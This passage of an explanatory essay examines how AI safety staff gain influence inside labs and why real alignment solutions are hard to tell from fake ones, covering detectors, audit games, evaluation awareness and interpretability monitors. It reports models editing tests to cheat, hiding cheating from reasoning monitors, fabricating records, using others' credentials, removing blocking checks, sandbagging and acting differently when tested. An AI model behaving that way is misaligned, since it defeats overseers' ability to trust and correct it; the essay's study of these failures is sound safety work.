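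A frontier lab's main task is to build capable models. If Hollander is right, an engineer who helped train the company's best model may get a better hearing for a safety objection than a specialist who spent the same years designing tests. Hollander also thought that a leader who breaks with the group's expectations may lose status unless its members believe she sincerely wants to belong. A researcher whose colleagues suspect she would rather the company didn't exist will therefore struggle to persuade them, however good her evidence. And because people have a separate balance in each group, she may have high standing among alignment researchers everywhere but little with her own company's product managers.

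Hollander proposed that high-status members of a group, who already have more credit, also lose less of it than marginal members do for the same act of dissent.

How much credit a person loses by an action also depends on their role. Hollander observed that a leader whose group expects new ideas can lose status by playing safe. Colleagues similarly expect a head of safety to raise problems, so she should lose little by presenting bad test results at a review meeting, and could lose a lot by keeping quiet before a launch that goes wrong. She uses up credit when she goes beyond what they expect, for example by asking them to stop a launch because of a hunch.

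Hollander offered a theory without data, and he acknowledged that no group holds a single, agreed opinion of each member. Later experiments and field studies complicate his theory. Phillips (2001) cites a series of them in which people of middling status conformed the most. High-status members felt secure enough to deviate, and low-status members felt free to defy the group. Those in the middle valued their membership but were not sure of keeping it. At a lab, the middle group includes a mid-level safety researcher with a good job and no great reputation, who may well be the person who tested the system.

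### Which alarm to raise

Safety staff have to decide when to use their influence, and they rarely know which problem will turn out to matter. Suppose a researcher finds 20 worrying results over several years. One would lead to a disaster and the other 19 are harmless, but they look alike. If her managers will delay three launches for her before they stop listening, she has a 15% chance of using one of those delays on the result that matters. If quick follow-up studies could rule out 14 of the harmless results, she would be choosing three from six, and her chance would rise to 50%. Time to investigate therefore protects her standing as well as improving the tests, and short deadlines take that time away.

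A member of the safety staff who delays a launch may lose credibility even when she is right, because her colleagues see the delay but not the accident it prevented. If the lab launches over her objection and nothing goes wrong, she looks too cautious.

Managers are likely to read too much into these quiet launches. Suppose they start with 50% confidence that her warnings are sound. If the warnings are sound, each model she flags has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and if they are worthless, the chance is zero. After ten flagged models have launched without trouble, the managers' confidence in her should fall only to 47%. Even if the risk were 10% per model, it should fall only to 26%, which is still too high to justify ignoring her warnings of a rare disaster.

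A researcher who knows this may decide to save her influence for a more dangerous launch. Suppose she has one effective objection left. The model about to launch has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and she expects next year's model to have a 10% chance. Waiting is the better choice if she has more than a 20% chance of still being there and being heard next year. But if each model looks more dangerous than the last, she will have the same reason to wait again next year, and she may never object.

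A safety researcher can rebuild her credibility by finding faults that her colleagues can check. An engineer who sees that she was right about a bug in his code has a reason to listen to her next time. But her skill at finding ordinary bugs may be weak evidence of her judgement about dangers that nobody has seen yet.

### What AI ethics staff have reported

Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethical standards into product development at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). These workers mostly dealt with harms such as bias rather than loss of control over AI, but like safety staff, they had to get product teams to do extra work for a benefit that was hard to see.

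They described three obstacles. Their companies organised work around product launches, so it was hard to get ethical questions prioritised. Managers rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethics was difficult to put into numbers. The companies also reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff kept losing the relationships and knowledge they depended on.

Hollander's theory suggests why reorganisation would reduce safety staff's influence so much. If a person's credit consists of her colleagues' impressions of her, she has to start again with almost none when she gets new colleagues.

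Ali and her colleagues concluded that workers took on great personal risk when they raised ethical issues, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. This is consistent with Hollander's suggestion that marginal members lose more by dissenting. The evidence is the workers' own accounts, though, and a manager might have described some of the same disputes as reasonable disagreements about priorities. Interviews also can't establish whether giving these staff more influence would prevent any harm, although they can show how staff experience losing it.

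### Risk officers before the financial crisis

Banks are one place to test that, because they employ risk managers to restrain colleagues who are making money. In 2007 and 2008, many of the risks those colleagues had taken caused losses at the same time.

At the investment bank Merrill Lynch, Jeffrey Kronthal had set informal limits of $3 billion to $4 billion on the firm's holdings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from pools of loans, many of them mortgages. Merrill dismissed him and two other bond managers in mid-2006, and its holdings were soon growing by $5 billion to $6 billion every quarter. When John Breit, a senior risk manager, objected to certain risks, his superiors ignored him and lowered the status of his job. *Lessons from the Financial Crisis for Risk Management* (Kashyap, 2010) quotes these details from the Wall Street Journal. Kronthal's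 limits did not outlast his dismissal because they were informal.

Kashyap, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote for the commission that investigated the crisis. He argued that rare, very large losses are hard to estimate before they happen, so risk managers have to restrain the employees who seem to earn the most with limits that look crude and subjective. The longer the bank happens to avoid such a loss, the harder those limits are to defend. He concluded that risk managers may be least effective when the danger is greatest.

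Merrill, like Challenger, is a case that people study because it went badly wrong. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, compared banks with good and bad outcomes. They studied 72 listed companies that held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and used the companies' public filings to measure the strength of risk management at each one from 1994 to 2009. They asked:

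- whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, and whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

They combined the answers into an index, using a statistical method that gives most weight to answers that tend to go together. Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across all the banks, tail risk averaged 4.7%.

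The table gives the differences associated with an index one standard deviation higher, a standard measure of how widely the banks varied.

| Comparison | Tail risk | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| Between banks, 2007–08, using the index from before the crisis | 10.6% lower | 89% higher |
| Between banks, 1995–2010 | 5.4% lower | 15.8% higher |
| Within the same bank over time, 1995–2010 | 13.2% lower | Higher |

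These percentages are relative to the average, so a 13.2% reduction would cut a typical bad-day loss from 4.7% to about 4.1%. That is a useful improvement, but a strong risk department did not make a bank safe. The 89% figure is much less reliable than it looks. Ellul and Yerramilli warn that the crisis-year comparison doesn't account for unobserved differences between banks and that the size of the effect would not carry over to normal years.

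Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, found a similar pattern in subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. A lender that can sell its loans to investors has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay, but a strong risk management department partly offsets this. Ellul and Yerramilli report that Keys and colleagues measured a risk manager's power by his or her share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives, and that lenders with more powerful risk managers had fewer defaults. Elsewhere in their paper, however, Ellul and Yerramilli say that a similar measure from the same study captures the power of the chief financial officer, so it is uncertain whose pay the result concerns.

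### Did the risk officers make the difference?

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and treat its risk officer well even if the officer has no effect on its risk-taking. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than the others did. This suggests that a near miss may not restore the standing of the people who gave warning.

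The link with tail risk held when each bank was compared with itself over time, so constant differences in culture can't fully explain it. But a bank's attitude can also change, and a board that has become nervous might promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year.

To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for a change in risk management that the bank's own attitude had not caused. Most banks strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. The researchers used the average improvement at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's own index in later years. Banks with a higher predicted index still had lower tail risk from 2001 to 2010. The method works only if what similar banks did in those years affected a bank's later risk solely through its risk management. That is doubtful, because a new banking law took effect in the same period and may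 have changed the business of large and small banks differently. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes can't explain the whole result.

The study is weaker evidence of the importance of the risk officer's personal standing than the index might suggest. When the researchers separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, higher pay was associated with better profits during the crisis, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better oversight. Within the same bank over time, neither pay nor oversight was significantly linked to tail risk when considered separately. Pay is also a rough measure of influence. Banks disclose it only for their five best-paid executives, and a risk officer was among them in about a fifth of cases, so the researchers had to estimate the rest.

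A job title alone may achieve very little. Two-fifths of the banks in the sample had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all did by 2008, the worst year of the crisis. After the crisis, Congress required large banks to have a risk officer and a risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* raises the possibility that banks complied but treated both as a nuisance.

The stock market gave bank managers little reason to strengthen risk management. Banks with strong risk management had higher share returns during the financial crisis, but not in other years. A risk officer who wanted more staff in 2005 could not have told the chief executive that investors would reward the bank for it. An AI lab's safety staff are in a similar position until something goes wrong, and they also lack the decades of loss data that banks have.

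### Ten people in a company of a thousand

Safety staff may have much less influence than even a weak chief risk officer. Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood, considered what they could still do in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025). He distinguished four situations in which people might try to reduce the risk from misaligned AI:

- A cautious developer wants a less than 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if they try hard to defeat its safety measures. Shlegeris calls this the "safety case" regime and doubts that competition will allow it.
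- A reasonable developer is in a great hurry and can't take such care.
- An unreasonable developer is also in a hurry, is bad at safety measures and puts little effort into them.
- A developer is fighting an existential war and would as soon lose control to AI as lose to its enemy.

He thought that people planned too much for responsible developers with a comfortable lead, and wanted more work on the unreasonable developer. In his example, ten employees are very worried about misalignment at a company that talks about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously. The company lets employees start projects without much permission. The ten have hardly any political capital, so they keep their jobs only if it is "easier for the company to let them do their thing than to fire them".

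This limits them to measures that need few resources and barely inconvenience other people. Shlegeris expects the company to remove any safety measure that makes somebody else's work harder. The ten can build something as complicated as they like, as long as only their own team has to deal with the complexity. In Hollander's terms, they have almost no credit and have to find work that doesn't use any.

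Shlegeris imagined ten safety staff having 3% of the company's computing power, and readers disputed the figure in the comments. One commenter, who had persuaded him to raise it, assumed a company of about 1,000 researchers, which would make the ten 1% of the total. He argued that they could get more than 1% of the computing power because some of their projects, such as monitoring how employees use the company's models, would look reasonable for other reasons too.

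Rohin Shah, drawing on his experience at Google, also began at 1% of the lab's computing power but lowered his estimate to about 0.3%. He argued that safety teams need less computing power than the teams that train models, and that the company presumably values their work less, or its other researchers would already be doing it. At a lab with a million chips, the two estimates amount to 30,000 chips and 3,000. Shah's reasoning fits an unsympathetic company better, because its managers decide what looks reasonable. But he also thought the team could do useful work with 0.3%, so the tenfold difference matters less than it appears to.

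Shah's more serious objection was that "approximately zero" useful measures leave everyone else's work unaffected. Large companies run complicated systems under many constraints, and even asking a colleague how something works takes their time. Another commenter agreed, adding that engineers who have just got a system working will resist any change that might break it unless they get something in return. Shah made a partial exception for checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact, which would disturb few people, particularly if managers could also learn something they wanted to know from the same analysis.

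Shlegeris replied that Shah was generalising too much from Google, which has more complicated systems than most companies. He may be right about a small lab, but the leading labs have grown a great deal, and one commenter pointed out that poor communication is normal in any fast-moving company of more than 1,000 people. Others feared that a lab might keep its teams from sharing information, confine its most important project to a small trusted group, or conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. In that last case, one employee's unpopular objections would damage the standing of people who had not yet joined.

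Both sides agreed the choice of people matters. Shah doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much, and the commenter who had argued for 3% accepted that some of the ten would need unusual energy and political skill. Shlegeris still thought ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk at such a company. His argument is most convincing for work the ten can do alone. Delaying a release makes other people's work harder, so a team that survives by staying out of the way will have little say over when the company launches a model.

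### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's Superalignment team started with far more than Shlegeris's ten would have. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a well-known alignment researcher. OpenAI publicly promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over the next four years.

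OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later, so the promise was smaller than it sounded. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, that fifth would be 2% of the total. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay also argued that 3% of a lab's computing power was probably more than OpenAI had promised.

The team never received anything close to the promised amount, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, according to Fortune, which spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, or whether to expect it in equal yearly shares or mostly at the end. With three years left, OpenAI could therefore refuse a request without clearly breaking its promise.

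Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. He said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

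Fortune's sources were anonymous, and Leike was describing a dispute that he had lost, but the two accounts agree about the shortage of chips. Neither explains why the team lost its influence. One possible reason is that Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and probably lost much of his standing with the managers who allocated the chips. If so, the team lost influence because of a decision that most of its members had no part in. Another possible reason is competition, since product teams could not use the chips that Leike's researchers were using.

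## Why is it hard to tell a real alignment solution from a fake one?

A fake alignment solution removes the visible signs of misalignment but leaves the misalignment, and a lab can end up with one without anyone lying. Even if OpenAI had given Leike's team all the computing power it promised, someone would still have had to judge whether the team's methods worked.

Suppose testers catch a coding model cheating, for example by editing the tests its code is meant to pass. Engineers write a detector for this kind of cheating and retrain the model, penalising it whenever the detector goes off. The training favours any change that leads to fewer alarms. The model may stop cheating, or it may cheat in ways the detector misses, and in either case the engineers could truthfully report that detected cheating is down by 95%.

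In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a model against signs of bad intentions in the reasoning it wrote out before answering. According to Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the training hid the model's cheating but did not remove it.

### Four ways that good behaviour can mislead

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wished in 2022 that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Engineers crash some cars in tests, and the results are a good guide to real crashes. If they miss a fault, a few people have accidents and the company recalls the cars. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, gives four reasons why a good test result is less reassuring for an AI system.

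Karnofsky named one difficulty after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while testers caught many of his rivals using drugs, and who turned out to have run a sophisticated doping programme. If researchers change a model's training and then see less deception, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. Karnofsky saw some use in the last possibility, because a lab could then deter most deception by auditing its models often enough.

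Another problem is that even a model that hides nothing may behave well while people can still modify it or shut it down, and behave differently when they no longer can. King Lear's two daughters flattered him while he had power over them, then despised him once he had given them his kingdom. Karnofsky compared the problem to Volkswagen, which programmed engines to run cleanly only during laboratory tests. Regulators could test those cars on the road, but nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to seize power to see what it does.

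Karnofsky's other two reasons concern systems that did not yet exist. Few models in 2022 could deceive their supervisors, so he compared studying deception in them to studying human medicine using only lab mice. He also warned that methods that work on systems about as capable as people might fail on far more capable ones. He compared preparing for those more capable systems to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

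Researchers now have many examples of deception to study. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that audits have caught models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such cases make experiments more realistic, but they also mean that labs already face the Armstrong problem.

### What a pass is worth

A lab never knows for certain which of its candidate solutions are real, but it can work out how much a test result should change its mind. Let r be the share of candidates that are real, t the probability that a real one passes the test, and f the probability that a fake one passes. Then

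P(real | pass) = (r × t) / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose 20% of candidate alignment solutions are real, and a test passes 95% of the real ones and 20% of the fakes. Out of 1,000 candidates, 190 of the 200 real ones pass, and so do 160 of the 800 fakes. A candidate that passes therefore has a 190 in 350 chance of being real, or about 54%.

Even if the test passed every real solution, the chance that a solution that passes is real would rise only to 56%. Cutting the share of fakes that pass from 20% to 5% would raise it to 83%. A manager should therefore care most about how often the test passes a fake. That rate is also harder to measure, because nobody has identified the most convincing fakes.

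Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that a fake will pass. If a lab tries five independent fakes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten, it is 89%. A team that keeps testing candidates until one passes will usually have something to show its managers, even if it never had a real solution.

Past failures should also affect how much the lab trusts a later pass. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is fairly easy, so that 40% of candidates are real, and a 50% chance that it is so hard that none are. On average, 20% of candidates are still real, and if the first one passes, the chance that it is real is still 54%. But if four candidates fail and the fifth passes, the chance that the fifth is real is only 21%, because the failures suggest that alignment is hard. A manager who hears about the pass but not the four failures will be much too confident.

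### Training against a detector or validating with it

A lab can use a misalignment test in two ways. It can train the model against the test until it passes, or it can save the test until training is over, discard any model that fails, and start again with a different method. Matt MacDermott (2025) argued in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that the first approach is doomed and the second is a good idea.

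In his example, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but it is easy to circumvent because every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned one that passes. If developers train against the test, a small adjustment is enough to make a failing model pass, and its chance of being aligned probably stays at 10%. If they instead use the test only to choose among finished models, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

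He illustrated this with two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds" and gives the money to the first who can. Bob puts up a poster offering his money to the first person who can say the phrase in French. Passers-by who see the poster look up the translation, so Bob gives his money to somebody no more likely than anyone else to speak French.

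The 50% figure follows arithmetically from the assumptions, while the 10% is MacDermott's judgement about what training would do. Validation is also expensive, because only 18% of the models in his example pass and a developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. A lab with a launch date and one nearly finished model has a reason to adjust that model rather than train more.

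MacDermott accepted that validation achieves little if the odds are bad enough. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to just 2%. A commenter added that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, which is the problem in the four-failures example. MacDermott replied that testing would still be useful wherever some ideas work and others don't.

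Others doubt that the two uses are so different. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that any ordinary training run already rewards many proxies for alignment. It recommends training on some and holding others in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against imperfect measures can produce the behaviour developers want, and cites current models, which it considers pretty well aligned in some important ways. It also lists a study by the research group FAR, *Avoiding AI Deception: Lie Detectors can either Induce Honesty or Evasion*. If training against a detector can produce either honesty or evasion, a lab that does so needs a second detector, not used in training, to find out which it got.

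Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a method between training and validation. Developers audit a model several times during training. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause, rewind the later stages of training, fix what they think went wrong and try again. They want to treat the cause "rather than simply masking the first symptoms". For example, they might find that a badly designed automatic grader had been rewarding cheating, and redesign it.

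Removing the cause of a failed audit is safer than penalising the model for failing it, because the developer then has a reason to expect better behaviour in situations the audit never covered. But developers still choose each change in response to audit results and stop when the warnings stop, so every round puts some selection pressure on the tests. According to the essay, a lab with excellent versions of all the tests it lists could plausibly go through thousands of rounds without much harm. With two or three tests and bad luck, a handful of rounds could let a misaligned model through.

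The arithmetic supports this contrast if the tests fail independently. If each test misses 20% of fakes, a fake has a 4% chance of passing two tests, and there is an 18% chance that at least one of five fakes passes both. Only about one fake in 15,600 would pass six tests, and even after 1,000 tries the chance that any fake had passed all six would be about 6%.

However, if one weakness lets a model pass all six tests, together they provide little more evidence than one. A lab could look for shared weaknesses by training a model against one detector and measuring how much worse the others become at catching the remaining misbehaviour. Anthropic also wants researchers who know all the tests to try building a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the tests need improvement, but failure is only weak evidence of safety because they can try only a few of the many possible misaligned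 models.

### Is it easier to check alignment research than to produce it?

Labs hope to have AI systems do much of the work of aligning later systems. This would produce far more proposed solutions than people could, and someone would have to judge them. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued that people only need to build an automated researcher that helps them make progress on alignment, rather than solve it once and for all. They can then concentrate on evaluating its work, which he claimed is "a lot easier" than generating it.

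For many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. The alignment researcher John Wentworth denies that this is true in general, and there are counterexamples in computer science. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. It is also easier to write a short program without a back door than to find a well-hidden back door in someone else's.

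Yudkowsky also rejects Leike's claim. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that AGI will not be limited to human ability, and that systems much smarter than people could learn from less evidence. People would then be checking the work of a system that understood the subject better than they did. Leike's more modest goal partly addresses this worry, because an automated researcher would not need to be far above human level to be useful.

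Carlsmith's essay made this dispute more precise by asking how people would check each kind of research. He distinguishes three broad kinds:

| Kind of work | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a clear measurement has improved | Reducing how often a model cheats |
| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a hidden objective |
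| Conceptual research | Think about it and argue | Working out which dangers a safety case has to cover |

He is fairly optimistic about normal science. People have a good record of judging it in fields such as biology and physics, and alignment researchers can run experiments much faster than biologists. He is most worried about conceptual research, because philosophers and forecasters of the distant future have argued for a long time without agreeing on much.

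The work that is easiest to check may also be the easiest to fake. Anyone can confirm that the rate of cheating fell from 30% to 2%, but no single measurement can show whether the model is aligned. Carlsmith writes that making a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, is at least partly conceptual because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk. Leike could therefore be right about most individual pieces of research and still wrong about the judgement that a release depends on.

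People usually judge a piece of work partly by what they know about whoever produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent and she doubts he could invent such a story. Carlsmith notes that if Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would prove nothing, because he could have invented it. Managers also have less reason to assume good intentions in an AI doing research than in a colleague they know, so they have to check its work more carefully.

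Mistakes are also more serious in alignment than in most research. Researchers who misjudge a method for making a model more capable can try again after the training run fails, but they may not get another attempt if they misjudge a safety case. According to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the market eventually corrects false beliefs about capability, because a weak model earns less money, while people can evaluate alignment only with fallible judgement.

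AI agents that do alignment research could lead a lab to a fake solution without intending to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which developers build agents that can do experimental alignment work, confirm that they are not scheming, and use them to produce a safety case for each new generation. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, who published the paper through the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argue that this plan could fail even if the agents are not secretly pursuing other goals, because alignment research includes many vague tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The agents' work would then contain systematic errors that people miss, which could result in a convincing safety assessment of a misaligned system.

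Carlsmith accepts that people may be unable to evaluate such work well enough, but he still thinks automation has a real chance of succeeding. He would automate experimental research first, then use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people catch them. That would at least give the lab a measured error rate for its checkers, which neither side of the dispute has been able to offer.

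### Audit games

Researchers can measure how well people detect a hidden fault by planting one. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate. The objective was to get high scores from the automated system that graded the model's answers during training, even where its scoring was known to be mistaken. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data all found the objective. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the fourth team could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, and failed.

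The researchers then compared eight auditing techniques, this time knowing the answer. Two of the most effective were searching the training data and using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many components, some with a recognisable meaning. Keyword searches worked only for someone who already knew what to look for. Having the model adopt a character other than its usual assistant was also promising and needed no special access. The character had the same knowledge but was less likely to conceal it.

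The result is encouraging for auditors inside a lab and discouraging for outside testers, who often have no more access than the team that failed. But four teams are a small sample, and their task was probably easier than a real audit in two ways. Anthropic had taught the model about its objective through specially written documents, which left clear traces in the training data. In an ordinary model, a bad aim might come from many small influences. The teams also examined only a model that did have a hidden objective, so the game could measure how often auditors catch a fake, but not how often they would wrongly condemn a sound model.

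Later benchmarks have replaced the human teams with AI agents, which allows many more trials. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these benchmarks to evaluate a new tool made from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

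Agents with this tool did better than agents without it on a benchmark that required a complete investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without access to the training data, which had been so useful to the teams in 2025. However, the tool's training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a plausible description can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to confirm the findings they reported.

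### When a model recognises the test

Auditors also have to allow for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

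A lab without that tool could have concluded that its new training method had solved the problem. Even the 8% figure may be too low, because the researchers reduced the model's awareness without eliminating it.

Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, but also in 5% to 24% of real ones.

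The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. A model succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test measured respect for warnings, but only 23% of the time when it guessed that the test measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in its material, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. A lab therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than the score. Hsu and Arnesen studied just six models and matched the test cases to real ones only approximately. But models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI could still use the test to compare them.

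The newest models are more aware of being tested than their predecessors. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator review the transcripts of its automated audits using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the investigator linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic did not report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers know that the audit is less reliable but not how to adjust its results.

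A small experiment on the related model Claude Fable 5.2 suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Cheating therefore fell by about 40% between versions without the line, but a tester who always included it would have reported a fall of 87%.

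peralice did this work in a couple of days, used a single environment for the comparison and called the results very tentative. The announcement was also much more obvious than the clues in a normal test. But the experiment shows how a lab could greatly overestimate its progress without making a mistake in its measurements.

Evaluation awareness appears in Chinese models as well as American ones. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It can also distort tests of a model's abilities. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. The company thinks its models may recognise tests more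 often than its researchers can detect.

### How reliable are the tools?

OpenAI combines three kinds of evidence so it doesn't depend on any one test. Fixed tests make it easy to compare models, but a new model may realise it is being tested in an environment that seemed realistic to the last one. Monitoring real use avoids much of this problem, but it can miss rare failures and anything the monitors don't recognise. OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour, changing the task after each attempt. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. If they find nothing, that is some reassurance, but how much depends on how well they find faults OpenAI already knows about.

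All three are easier when a model writes out its reasoning, but this evidence is getting weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down how. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, which relays reporting by Axios, some unreleased models have also produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors.

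Interpretability could help because it does not rely on what the model writes. Researchers once hoped to understand every part of a network, but by 2025 several promising methods had disappointed them. Attempts at AI lie detection generally did no better than simpler techniques, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up that year on reverse-engineering whole models and turned to problems where it could measure its progress.

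Some researchers still think a full account of how a model works is possible. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire re-examined GPT-2 XL, a small, old model. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. With modern AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda replies in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that knowing what some neurons do doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that responds to pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. A lab could expose a fake by finding one such combination, but it would have to rule them all out to certify a model as safe.

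On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed course, from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team says these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, similarly describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood and warns that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops. An alarm from one of Anthropic's monitors is a good reason to investigate a model, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, unless the lab knows how many real problems the monitor misses.

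## How do labs settle disputes over safety evidence?

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm two weeks before a launch. An interpretability researcher thinks the model has a hidden aim, and the engineer who trained it thinks it's a false alarm. The executives deciding whether to launch probably can't interpret the model's internal activity themselves, so they have to choose whom to believe.

A lab learns little by asking the developers of a safety method whether it works. Suppose 20% of candidate alignment solutions work, and developers vouch for 95% of those that work and 80% of those that don't, because they sincerely believe in their own methods. Their endorsement would raise the chance that a solution works from 20% to only 23%. An endorsement from a colleague with no stake in the method, who vouches for 85% of the solutions that work and 30% of those that don't, would raise it to 41%.

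The outcome also depends on who has the burden of proof. Missing evidence favours launching if objectors have to prove danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to before the Challenger launch, but it counts against launching if the lab has to show that its model is safe.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it puts the burden of proof on the lab. The lab starts with a claim, such as "this model will not steal its own weights". It divides that claim into smaller ones that would together establish it, and supports each with evidence such as test results, logs or expert opinion. A reviewer then looks for claims the evidence doesn't support, routes to disaster the claims leave out, and doubtful assumptions that several claims depend on.

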